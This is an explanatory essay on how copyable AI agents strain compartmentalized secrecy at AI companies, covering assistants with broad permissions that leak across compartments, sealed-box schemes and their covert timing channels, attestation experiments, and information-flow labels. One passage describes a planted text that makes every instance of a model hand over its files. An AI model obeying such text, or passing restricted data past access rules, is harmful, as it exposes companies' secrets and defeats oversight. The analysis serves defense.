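# How copyable AI researchers change secrecy inside AI companies

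## What can be copied, and what a compartment protects

The main technical secrets of companies that build advanced AI systems are their trained models and the research methods that produced them. An old way to protect such secrets is to divide them among employees, so that no single theft or bribe yields everything. This method developed around human workers, but AI agents now do part of the research at these companies, and they differ from employees in ways that matter for the method. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. An agent can plan, run programs, search databases and correct errors over many steps.

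A researcher who joins a project on how to choose training data may need months to learn it. She reads old code, asks colleagues why an experiment failed, and finds out which results nobody trusts. What she learns is in her head, so the next newcomer has to start over. An AI agent starts from whatever the project has written down. If the notes are good enough for one agent, they are good enough for a thousand, and a company with enough hardware can start all thousand in minutes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own systems, describes software that starts new deployments of a model in seconds.

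Groups of nearly that size already exist. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers set around 950 agents to search a massive DNA database. The agents worked with only high-level direction from scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The task was biology, but copying works the same way for AI research. Coding agents also help human newcomers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic publication in which new data scientists feed the entire codebase to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, "to get productive quickly."

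The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* goes much further, arguing that a firm of AI workers could duplicate its best engineers with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact, whereas people spend years or decades teaching one another because biological brains can't be copied. The author gives this picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. However, a copy of a present-day agent starts only with what somebody wrote down or trained into it.

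### Where an agent's knowledge sits

An agent's knowledge can sit in the model's weights, in its context, or in stores that it can search.

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted in training, hundreds of billions of them in a large model, stored in one or more files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. People cannot read its contents directly, but what it learned in training comes out in its answers, so anyone allowed to question the model might be able to extract a secret it was trained on. Copying is quick inside a data center. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a setup that sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to six inference engines, the systems that run the model, after every training step. Each update takes 15 to 18 seconds, mostly for gathering, converting and loading the weights. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds for models of up to about a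 trillion parameters, sent from 256 training processors to 128 others. These speeds depend on very fast internal links, and a thief with an ordinary outside connection would need far longer. A company can erase every copy of the files, but it cannot delete a single fact from them directly, because training spreads the fact over many numbers. To remove the fact, it has to train the model further or go back to a version that never had the fact in its training data.

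An instance is one running copy of a model. Its context is the text it is working from, which consists of its instructions, the documents it has opened and the notes it has written so far. Whoever operates the server or keeps the logs can also read that text. Someone can copy a context by passing the text to another instance. The context is lost when the run ends unless a person or program has saved it, and logging software may save it without anyone having considered whether it should.

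Stores are the most familiar of the three. They include files, code repositories, databases and the memory notes that one instance leaves for later ones. Access rules decide who can open them, and an agent's access depends on the account it runs under. People can copy a store like any other file, and deleting it means finding the backups and downloads too. Google DeepMind describes a newer kind of store called a "skill," a set of instructions, often a simple text file, for performing a task and producing a particular result. Skills put some of the craft that scientists used to learn only through years of practice into a form that can be shared. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, has distilled parts of her research process into skills.

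Two instances of one model share weights, including everything training put in them, but each has its own context. If one instance spends the day in the training team's repository and another spends it on the data team's experiments, by evening neither holds any trace of the other's work. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) builds on this separation, which lets several instances of a language model each hold private information.

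A thousand agents do not automatically share what they know. Pooling, which means gathering several compartments' information in one model, memory store or agent, needs a route. Agents can write to a shared store or pass messages, or the company can train the next version of the model on what they did. Companies already routinely train models on their own output for other purposes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, training shifts the weights toward the attempts that scored well, and the inference engines then receive the new weights. *FlashNext-RL* and *fabric-lib* are meant to speed up this loop. A company that trained on its own research agents' transcripts would be running the same loop on confidential material, and something from every team could end up in one file of weights. Experiments would be needed to show how much detail survives. *Securing AI Algorithmic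 Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the research organization RAND, already includes control over the use of secret methods as training data among the fairly basic precautions.

### Silos and compartments

A silo is knowledge that stays within one team, whether by habit, friction or design. Most silos are accidental. The data team may not know how the training team sets up its runs because the code is in another repository, the documentation is out of date, and the one person who understands it is busy. These silos lead to repeated work and slow down newcomers. They also protect the knowledge, though nobody planned it, because a thief or a disloyal employee faces the same obstacles.

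Agents quickly break down this kind of silo. In the Anthropic publication that Toner and colleagues quote, Claude Code finds the relevant documentation, explains how data pipelines depend on one another, and replaces older catalog tools. This improves productivity, but it also removes an obstacle that may never have been in anyone's security plan.

A compartment is a deliberate silo with a list of the people allowed in. The list follows a need-to-know rule, under which people must be trustworthy and also need the information for their task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to learn how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and she downloads it to her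 laptop. Under an informal need-to-know rule, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but not the recipe itself.

Formal compartments add codewords, separate nondisclosure agreements and software that enforces the access list. A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a sanitized summary and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because no such transfer has happened before. At the strictest level, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on removable media under a two-person rule.

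An intruder who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets everything in the first version of the story and only a summary in the later ones. Fewer people know the whole recipe, so there are fewer people to bribe or hire away. But the compartment also causes delays, and she can no longer look through the recipe and notice something the summary's author missed, a loss that is harder to measure. AI research often needs people who can combine ideas from several areas, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard a ban on working across compartments as particularly difficult in this field.

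Compartments also limit the damage from insiders, meaning anyone whose authorized access could do harm, on purpose or by accident. The word has always meant people, but Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, extends it to AI agents, which can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. This broader definition is useful as long as it implies nothing about motives. An agent that copies a secret file into the wrong folder has caused an insider incident, whether or not it had anything like an intention.

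### Why methods are harder to lock up than weights

The two assets need different defenses. Weights are a discrete object, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and off every laptop. Their size also helps, because hundreds of gigabytes are hard to move unnoticed.

The other asset is algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' term for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include discoveries about how to train a model, ways to improve it after the main training run, and ways to run it more cheaply. These insights are very valuable. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

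An insight can exist at once in code, an internal document, a slide and the memories of a dozen people. Many employees need it to do their jobs. It may also be short enough to leak in conversation. Experts at the RAND workshop that the framework draws on pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Some large insights are easier to defend, since a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is hard to memorize, but the company cannot count on its best ideas being that large.

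Weights and training methods also differ in what a thief gains from them. Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but the thief needs the computing power, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

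### What changes when the worker is an agent

If an agent works for both Dr. Chen's team and the team with the recipe, and keeps notes from one day to the next, within weeks those notes may contain the recipe, the data experiments and the reasons why one affects the other. This store of notes pools information that the company's rules allowed no one person to have, and anyone who gets into it gets both compartments at once. Using separate agents with separate notes would avoid the problem but give up much of the benefit, since a good deal of an agent's value comes from finding connections between teams' work.

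Indirect access does not require shared memory. Suppose Dr. Chen cannot open the training team's repository but her assistant can, because someone gave it broad permissions to make it more useful. She asks which data to collect next. The assistant searches everything its account can reach, retrieves the recipe, and bases its answer on it. She now has information from a repository she cannot open, and she may not realize it. The access log may show only the assistant's account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this among the ways insights leak and note that security practitioners at leading AI companies regard it as a growing concern. An intruder who has taken over Dr. Chen's account could use the same route.

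An engineer who leaves for a competitor takes only the know-how she remembers and can put into words. To make agents productive, a company has every reason to write down the rest as well, in skills, notes and records of failed experiments. Someone can then steal the know-how as a file that another agent can use, though it is unclear how complete that file would be. Google DeepMind claims only that skills make some tacit knowledge portable, and it reports that early scaffolding, the code around a model that supplies memory and tools, often transferred badly to other agent systems and to later models. A thief may therefore get less from such a file than its owner does. New standards for connecting agents should reduce the need for custom scaffolding, which would probably narrow that gap.

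On the other hand, a company can make software workers forget. Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, which means that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun drop this assumption by adding an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories, and they let the other players see that someone has taken it, because a promise to forget is worth little if nobody can check it. People cannot make that promise credibly, but an AI instance can come closer if it runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that keeps even the machine's operator from reading the data and can prove to outsiders which program is running.

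*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies the idea to an inventor who fears that a buyer will inspect an invention and then use it without paying. AI agents in secure hardware examine the secret and negotiate, and in the paper's model the arrangement still works when the agents make moderate errors. The same arrangement could in principle help Dr. Chen. An AI instance would read the recipe and her data plans together, return one recommendation, and end, so that no remaining person or agent knew both. With human compartments, her company could get that recommendation only by clearing somebody for both sides.

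Both papers are theoretical, and neither includes a test of the scheme inside an AI company. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that software can keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it, and that researchers have broken into trusted hardware by watching timing and memory patterns. The recommendation also reveals information, and a user allowed to ask a hundred questions could work out a good part of the recipe. Audit logs are a more ordinary obstacle, because a company that wants to check what its agents did has to keep a record of what they read, and that record is another copy of the secret.

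## Economic arguments about copying and secrecy

Firms divided knowledge among employees long before AI agents existed, and economists have offered several reasons, including preventing theft. Liebeskind (1996), in *Knowledge, Strategy, and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that a firm can protect knowledge better than contracts between separate businesses can. An employer can set rules of conduct, split a task so that few people see all of it, and defer part of employees' pay so that only those who stay receive it.

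*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) models young businesses whose profits come from something an employee could take, such as a technique or client relationships. The founder has to give employees access to it so they can work, and has to make protecting it more profitable for them than stealing it. The model predicts large, steep hierarchies with promotion by seniority in businesses that depend mostly on physical capital. A steep hierarchy lets few people get close enough to the source of the profits to start a rival with it. In businesses that depend mostly on people's skills, the model predicts flat hierarchies in which employees move up or leave.

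Firms also divide knowledge to save experts' time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) observe that most know-how in knowledge work is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching what succeeds and fails and cannot write it down as rules. An expert can apply it only in person, during the hours she works. In their model, less knowledgeable workers attempt problems first and pass only those they cannot solve to experts. The experts never see the routine problems, and the other workers may never learn how the experts handled the hard ones.

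Copyable workers weaken the argument for saving experts' time, since a company can run as many copies of an expert as its hardware allows, but they don't weaken the argument for guarding against theft. In a company of human researchers, scarce time and limited memory already keep some information from spreading. A company of AI agents would have to restrict that information deliberately.

### Patel's automated firm

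In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a firm with hardly any internal barriers to sharing information. Its workers are future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Patel thinks this picture is more likely to be wrong than right. His argument has three main steps.

The firm first copies its workers. Because the cost of training is spread over thousands of copies, it can afford to give them far more expertise than any human employee has, including close knowledge of every system and codebase the firm uses. It can also copy managers and whole teams that work well together. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers and reviewing every proposed code change.

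Then it merges what the copies learn. Each copy encounters different customers and bugs, and all of that experience goes to a central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar". The copies could send written summaries or their internal representations, or engineers could edit specific insights into the central model's weights. A human chief executive sees dashboards and filtered reports, whereas the central model would have something close to the full record.

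The last step is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The central model produces specialized copies, such as a data center operator that understands every component in the cluster, and later absorbs what they learn on the job.

Patel concludes that intellectual property becomes the essence of the firm, because skilled labor no longer sets companies apart if anyone can copy it. General Motors could hire as many Tesla engineers as it liked, or run equally skilled AI engineers, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data used to train it unless it stole them.

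These ideas are in tension because merging puts all the firm's knowledge in one place, while the conclusion implies that this knowledge is the firm's most valuable asset. The firm Patel describes would have the most to lose from a theft and the fewest barriers to limit one. Whether a real company would go that far depends on the drawbacks of sharing, how much the company gains from specialists, and how much of its know-how is ever recorded in files.

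Arrow (1962) supports Patel on the cost of sharing. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, he pointed out that if passing on information costs nothing, it is efficient to give it to everyone who could use it. Between companies, this conflicts with the inventor's wish to be paid. Inside one company nobody has to buy the information, so the argument for sharing is stronger, but it leaves out the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret is worth $1 billion and that each extra worker with access adds a 0.5 percent yearly chance of losing it. The expected loss is then $5 million a year per worker, and copying doesn't reduce it, even if it cuts the time needed to teach each worker from six months to a tenth of a second.

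Specialization gives secrets only limited protection. Patel expects AI workers to specialize in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which take up many of a model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. He expects the copies to share most facts, because facts take up few parameters. Llama-7B, with 7 billion parameters, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore hold most known facts in less than 1 percent of its parameters.

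A training recipe is closer to a fact than to a skill. Many of the secrets most worth stealing are short, so the company would save little storage by leaving them out of any copy. Specialization does help in another way, because a copy that operates a data center has no use for the recipe and can do nearly all its work without it. Exclusions sacrifice more work when they affect research agents, which might find a use for almost anything.

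The strongest objection to Patel's picture is that some know-how is never recorded in a file. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs retell management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka's story about engineers at Matsushita Electric trying to build a home bread-making machine in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and X-ray comparisons of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves revealed nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months at an Osaka hotel watching the head baker and practicing a distinctive stretch-and-twist motion. She and the engineers then needed another year to build the motion into the machine. Neither a thief with every Matsushita file in 1985 nor a perfectly copyable AI worker at the company would have had the baker's technique.

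Machine learning reduces this obstacle, because a model can learn from examples that nobody has turned into rules. Chatterji and colleagues use the term "machine-tacit knowledge" for knowledge that ends up in the weights but that nobody can state. Copying the weights passes it to another machine without anyone having to explain it. The model still needs examples to train on, such as code changes, chat messages and records of failed runs. It can't learn from a researcher's private doubt about a benchmark until she acts on it or mentions it.

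As a company captures more of its employees' tacit knowledge, it has less to fear from a star engineer's resignation and more to fear from anyone who can read the central store. Tacit expertise cannot be seized or repossessed, according to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), because it is part of the person who has it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI turns this kind of local knowledge into something an owner can transfer, and that control therefore moves toward the center of the firm. Goldfarb's comment on their chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes the same mechanism as headquarters gaining access to what only the people on the spot used to know.

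If that is right, the model of Rajan and Zingales suggests that AI companies should become more like firms built on physical capital, with steeper hierarchies and fewer people near the source of the profits. This prediction extrapolates from a theory about human staff, and it differs from the firm Patel describes, in which every copy knows nearly everything.

Secrecy might also matter less than Patel's conclusion implies. Chatterji and colleagues ask how long very capable AI would take to uncover a competitor's valuable intellectual property, but don't answer the question. If it would take a few weeks, compartments protect only a few weeks' lead, and a company should not give up much research speed for that. Weights and private data would still be worth guarding, since a rival cannot work out the contents of a particular file by reasoning alone.

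### Hanson's sealed box

The economist Robin Hanson has described a way to use copying to keep pieces of knowledge separate. In *Bits Of Secrets*, he notes that secrets are "lumpy", in that sharing one implication can reveal others. For example, if you persuade a friend to skip a party by telling them their ex will be there, they also learn that the ex is in town and on good terms with the host.

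Suppose that minds can be copied and erased, as in Hanson's scenario of "ems", human brains emulated on computers. A copy of you and a copy of your friend meet in an isolated box. Your copy explains everything, and your friend's copy asks questions, then chooses "yes" or "no". The box is then erased, and the two originals receive only that one-bit answer. Your friend has good reason to believe it, because their own copy gave it after seeing the evidence.

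The short-lived AI instance that could advise Dr. Chen without showing her the recipe would work the same way. In some ways it suits the box better than an em, which brings a lifetime of memories in with it.

Hanson lists several ways in which more than one bit could get out:

- The request is a clue. Proposing the box shows that you have a secret bearing on the party, and paying for it shows that you think the secret matters.
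- Requests for unusual sources, made from inside the box, hint at the subject. Caching can reveal them too, because recently used material loads faster afterward.
- Running time can carry a message. The friend's copy could stretch or shorten the conversation to encode part of what it has learned, and could do the same with a stated degree of confidence.
- Threats can corrupt the answer. Inside the box, your copy might reveal that you have arranged to harm your friend unless the answer is "no".

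Hanson's remedies are to run every box for a standard time, give every box the same wide set of sources, prevent anyone from observing which sources it uses, and return no confidence level. To guard against threats, an independent judge who is hard to hurt could join the copies and make the box return "void". To save money, people could bet on what a box would return and run only a small share of the boxes.

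*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends the idea to police work, where short-lived copies could search private information and report only violations of the law. Hanson also expects most ems to fear "mind-theft", partly because a stolen copy exposes its owner's secrets. A company whose agents know its methods faces the same risk. The box protects a secret from the person asking, but not from someone who steals the copy before it is erased.

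One can put a ceiling on what leaks through the answers. If each answer carries at most *k* bits and someone asks *q* questions, the whole set of answers can take at most 2^(*kq*) forms. The asker cannot tell apart more possible secrets than that, so the leak is at most *k* × *q* bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among 1,048,576. A thousand can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is room for about 125 characters of plain text. This invented recipe needs 117:

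*Web 60%, code 25%, math 15%; batch 4M tokens; peak rate 0.0003; warm up 2,000 steps; long documents for the last 10%.*

The asker reaches the ceiling only if each question halves the remaining possibilities and the box answers it. A box that will only compare two of Dr. Chen's own plans reveals much less. But *k* must include everything the asker can observe. Adding "void" as a third answer raises it from 1 bit to about 1.6. If the asker can distinguish 16 running times, each question can carry 4 more bits, and a thousand yes-or-no questions could carry up to 625 bytes.

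Copying also makes *q* hard to control. A limit of five questions per user does little if one person can start 200 agents under separate accounts, because together they can ask the full thousand. The limit has to apply to the total number of questions asked about the secret, across all users.

Ordinary work needs answers much longer than a single bit. A 300-word reply is roughly 1,800 bytes, enough for more than a dozen such recipes. Most honest replies would contain none, but the length limit no longer rules them out, so someone has to inspect the content. The box therefore suits decisions such as whether to merge two projects or fund an experiment, but not open-ended research conversation, which is a large part of what makes an AI assistant useful.

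Counting the bits disclosed also doesn't measure harm. *NDAI Agreements* points out that an announcement during the Second World War that a controlled nuclear chain reaction worked would have steered rival programs away from dead ends, without revealing any method. Similarly, an AI company could lose much of its lead on a new technique by truthfully answering "yes" to a single question, such as whether the technique works.

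### Arrow's paradox and the NDAI scheme

Unlike Hanson's friend, who only wants advice, a buyer wants the secret itself. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that this makes a sale difficult, because buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. He argued that legal protection helps only in part, because an item of information is hard to define precisely, any productive use of it reveals something, and staff move between firms.

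*NDAI Agreements* models the paradox as a bargaining game. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and develops the idea alone at a lower value. If AI agents bargain in a trusted execution environment, the inventor's agent can show the whole invention to the buyer's agent. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either agent rejects the deal, the hardware deletes the session.

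In the model, the agents split the gain from the deal equally. If an invention is worth $100 million with investment and $40 million without it, the inventor gets $70 million and the buyer gets $30 million. A cap on the buyer's spending and a minimum price for the seller limit the damage from agents' mistakes. The model treats those mistakes as unrelated to the invention's complexity, although agents might be more likely to misjudge a novel training method.

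The hardware may fail too, so the scheme can split the encrypted secret among several hardware providers, *k* of whom would have to collude to recover it. (This *k* has nothing to do with the bits above.) Each colluder would gain an equal share of the secret's value, or pay a penalty *C* if caught. If *p* is the chance of detecting any one breach, collusion does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

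*k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three providers, a $10 million penalty and a 50 percent chance of detection, the limit is $210 million. Above the limit, the inventor reveals only part of the invention. The formula assumes that each breach has an independent chance of being detected. If the three providers use the same chip, and a method of breaking it is detected either at all three or at none, the limit drops to $30 million.

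A more basic limitation for compartments inside a company is that the NDAI scheme protects the secret only if the negotiation fails, since the buyer gets the invention if it succeeds. Hanson's box never releases the secret, so it is closer to what a company needs when two teams must coordinate without learning each other's methods. NDAI fits better between companies, for instance when an AI developer is considering buying a startup's training technique, but the startup doesn't want to reveal it before being paid and the developer doesn't want to pay before seeing it.

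The scheme also depends on agents speaking openly when they are safe, but in a test of ten language models, they often did not. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave each model ten inventions to sell under four conditions. The prompt told the model that it was either outside or inside secure hardware. In two of the "inside" conditions, the model could also use a tool that returned an attestation, the hardware's proof of which program is running, and the check either passed or failed. Another model scored each reply from 0 for no disclosure to 1 for full disclosure, across 2,000 runs.

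The average score was 0.30 when models were told there was no secure hardware and 0.45 when they were told there was. A passed check raised it only to 0.47, and a failed one cut it to 0.09. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a passed one, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. On average, the unsupported claim in the prompt raised the score far more than the passed check did. This is bad for the scheme because the proof adds little and a liar can make the same claim.

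None of the models ran in secure hardware, and the proofs were simulated. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign that a model believes it is safe, which holds only if the model bargains as the theory says it should. Still, in *NDAI Agreements* the inventor's agent reveals everything once the hardware is secure, whereas the models' average reply revealed less than half even when the check passed.

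### An illustrative calculation

The arguments so far give little idea of how much a compartment is worth. A small calculation helps, though all its numbers are invented. In this example, a company has 200 people, and each, independently of the others, has a 0.5 percent chance per year of being compromised through a bribe, a stolen password or a grudge.

If all 200 people know every secret and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent, and any compromise exposes everything. Suppose the company instead divides the people and the secrets into ten equal compartments, with 20 people in each. Each compartment then has a 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5 percent, chance of exposure, so the company should expect to lose about 9.5 percent of its secrets in a year. The chance that something leaks is still 63 percent, but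 the typical leak is smaller, and the chance of losing everything in the same year is about one in 16 billion.

The chance that any one secret is exposed is 1 − 0.995^*m*, where *m* is the number of people through whom an intruder could reach it. For a given *m*, the company's organization chart does not affect this chance.

| Arrangement | People who can reach a given secret | Expected share exposed per year |
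|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 200 | 63% |
| Ten compartments of 20 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Ten compartments of 19, plus 10 administrators who see everything | 29 | 13.5% |
| Ten compartments of 20, each also open to two other teams through their assistants | 60 | 26% |
| Ten compartments of 20, plus one assistant that reads everything and answers anyone | 200 | 63% |

The last row shows the effect of indirect access. The access lists are unchanged, but an intruder in any of the 200 accounts can ask the assistant for information from the other compartments. The company still has ten compartments, but its exposure is the same as if it had none. This calculation is based on the assistant answering every question in full. If it reads only what the person asking could open, the figure goes back to 9.5 percent, plus whatever risk the assistant itself adds. A 5 percent yearly chance that someone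 breaks into the assistant's own account or logs would bring the total to about 14 percent.

This kind of reasoning can show the direction of the effect and the conditions for it, but not its size. Exposure rises with the number of people who can reach a secret, and an assistant raises that number unless something limits its answers. The size of the effect depends heavily on the 0.5 percent risk per person. If careful hiring and better passwords cut that risk to 0.05 percent, the company with no compartments would face a 9.5 percent chance of losing everything, the same expected loss as with ten compartments at the higher risk. The calculation also treats a tenth of the secrets as worth a tenth of the total. A thief gains little from one part of a training method that needs all ten, but may not need the other nine compartments if the first contains the best idea.

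Independence is doubtful even for people, since one fraudulent email can fool several colleagues, and it is much harder to defend for copies. If 200 instances of one model replace the 200 people, still in ten compartments of 20, a piece of text that makes one instance hand over its files will probably work on the others, because they have the same weights. If there is a 10 percent yearly chance that an attacker finds such a text and gets it into every compartment, on top of each instance's separate 0.5 percent risk, the expected share exposed rises from 9.5 to about 19 percent. The chance of losing all ten compartments rises from one in 16 billion to at least one in ten, and adding more compartments cannot bring it below one in ten.

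A shared flaw does not always make the company worse off on average. If the only risk were one flaw with a 0.5 percent chance of being found, the 200 copies would face a 0.5 percent chance of total loss, compared with 63 percent for 200 people who all know everything and each independently have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it. Dividing the copies into compartments would not help, because either all of them would fail or none would. A company can also fix a flaw in every copy at once, which it cannot do with employees.

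Compartments keep some of their value if the attacker's text cannot get from one to the next. That requires separate networks, documents and message channels, because giving each instance its own context does not help if they all read the same poisoned file. A company could also run different models in different compartments, so that one trick is less likely to work in all of them. Some compartments would then have to use a weaker model than the company's best, and models trained on similar data may share flaws anyway.

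## Access rules applied to workers that can be copied

An assistant that reads everything and answers anyone can defeat a company's compartments even if its access lists don't change. Computer scientists met an early version of this problem in the late 1960s, when people with different security clearances began to share large computers. A program opened files on each user's behalf, and the same program might have opened somebody else's file a moment earlier. The rules these scientists wrote for programs also fit AI agents, and they define precisely what it means for compartments to collapse.

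### Reading up and writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) divides the contents of a computer into subjects and objects. Objects are mostly files, and subjects are running programs that act for users. Every subject and object has a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, which correspond to compartments. A subject may read an object only if its level is at least as high as the object's and its categories include all of the object's. This rule is usually called "no read up."

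That rule alone leaves a gap, since a program that can read a secret file and write to a public one can copy secret text into the public file. In a later volume of the same series, Bell (1974) explained why the system should close this gap. If a program copies the text, whether through malice or a bug, the public file's label no longer matches its contents, and the system can't control who reads the text. The system therefore has to stop a program from having both kinds of access at once, a second rule better known as "no writing down."

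Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, expressed both rules as one condition. Leave the levels aside and write *L*(*x*) for the set of compartment labels on *x*. Information may flow from *x* to *y* only if

*L*(*x*) ⊆ *L*(*y*),

which means that *y* has every label that *x* has. Anything made from both *x* and *y* gets the union of their labels, *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*). Ten compartments give 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of labels, from the empty set to all ten. They form a lattice, a structure in which any two sets have a smallest set that contains both and a largest set that both contain.

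In Denning's model, information flows whenever one item affects another, even if nobody copies any text. Suppose an agent has instructions to delete a note if the secret recipe uses synthetic data, and to keep it otherwise. If the note is still there later, anyone who knows the instructions learns that the recipe doesn't use synthetic data. The note therefore needs the same label as the recipe, whether or not the agent ends up deleting it.

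A program also needs its own label, which grows as the program reads. Weissman (1969), in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, called this label the "high-water mark," after the ring that water leaves around a bathtub. When program *p* reads *x*, its label becomes *L*(*p*) ∪ *L*(*x*), and any new file it creates gets the same label. The label can't grow beyond a fixed ceiling, which in ADEPT-50 was the set of categories that the user and her terminal shared. Denning pointed out that without a ceiling, an unclassified user could raise her own clearance by opening top secret files.

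Bell's version lets a program lower its current level, and the system checks the change only against the files the program has open at the time. That check would be too weak for an agent, because a file stays in the agent's context after the agent closes it, so the high-water mark is the better fit.

### Two compartments, A and B

Let A be the compartment for the training recipe and B the one for the data experiments. The company starts two instances of a model trained on neither, so both begin with no labels. One reads the recipe and takes on the label {A}. The other reads the experiments and takes on the label {B}. The instances have identical weights, but neither may message the other because neither label contains the other.

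Now the company adds a memory file that both instances write to. The file must have the labels {A, B}, or the writes would break the rule. An instance can write to the file without changing its own label, but when the A instance reads the file, its label becomes {A, B}. It can then no longer write to A's ordinary files, because people cleared only for A read them. Dr. Chen can't open the memory file, even to read the parts that came from her own team. The company could label each entry separately, but she still couldn't read any entry that combined information from A and B.

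Weights are the extreme case because they affect every word a model produces. If the company trains the model on both instances' transcripts, the new weights have the labels {A, B}. Each new instance then starts with both labels before it has read anything, and even its answer to a question about the weather carries them. Deleting the transcripts or starting a fresh instance doesn't remove the labels, which last as long as the weights do.

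| Item | Labels | Who may read or query it |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on neither compartment | none | Everyone |
| Instance that has read only the recipe | A | People cleared for A |
| Instance that has read only the experiments | B | People cleared for B, including Dr. Chen |
| Memory to which both instances write | A, B | People cleared for both |
| Model trained on both compartments | A, B | People cleared for both |

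Compartments can collapse when a model is trained on information from more than one of them. The company can restrict the model to people cleared for everything in it, or let others query it and give up the guarantee that information from each compartment stays there. If nobody in the company belongs to two compartments, the first option leaves the model with no permitted users. Some researchers try to avoid this choice by training models with separate access levels. A model's compartment labels mean that nobody has ruled out extracting restricted information by asking for it, not that anyone has shown it can be done.

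### Why labels spread

Under these rules, labels can be added to a set but never removed, and every added label reduces the number of permitted readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the rule in terms of people. If three people may read one source, three may read another, and two people are on both lists, only those two may read a text based on both sources.

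An agent with a permanent memory can soon reach the point where no employee may read what it writes. In a hypothetical company with 200 employees and ten compartments, each employee has clearance for three compartments, and the clearances are spread evenly. About 60 people may read a text based on one compartment, 13 may read a text based on two, one or two may read a text based on three, and nobody may read a text based on four. If the agent gets one task at a time, each from a compartment picked at random, there is an 81 percent chance that its first five tasks will cover at least four compartments, in which case no employee may read what it writes next. On average, it takes about 29 tasks to cover all ten.

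With an ordinary program, the system can sometimes avoid this. Denning described a compiler that works out which inputs can affect each result, so that a result gets only the labels it needs. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, which mixes everything in its context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs, and that labels therefore build up until every piece of data is labeled "everything" and the labels are useless. Weissman had earlier noticed a milder form of this in ADEPT-50, which tended to overclassify files that a job created late in its run.

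Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation without a language model to measure how far the layout of a group of agents can slow the spread of a "sensitive" label. In the basic setup, five agents divided up tasks of 20 tool calls each, and some calls brought in sensitive data. Any agent that handled such data was permanently labeled sensitive. The researchers measured harm as the share of tool calls that either brought in sensitive data or were made by an agent already labeled sensitive, since a strict system might block those calls.

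When each task included four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central hub raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with directly linking the agents that needed to communicate. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But a company has to monitor the links, and a network that connects every pair of agents has 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20. No layout stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels. The simulation can't show how often a real company's work would be blocked, because its tasks are random diagrams rather than research projects.

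### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to run a separate instance, with its own memory, for each compartment. Copying makes this easy, but then only a person cleared for both compartments can connect findings from the two.

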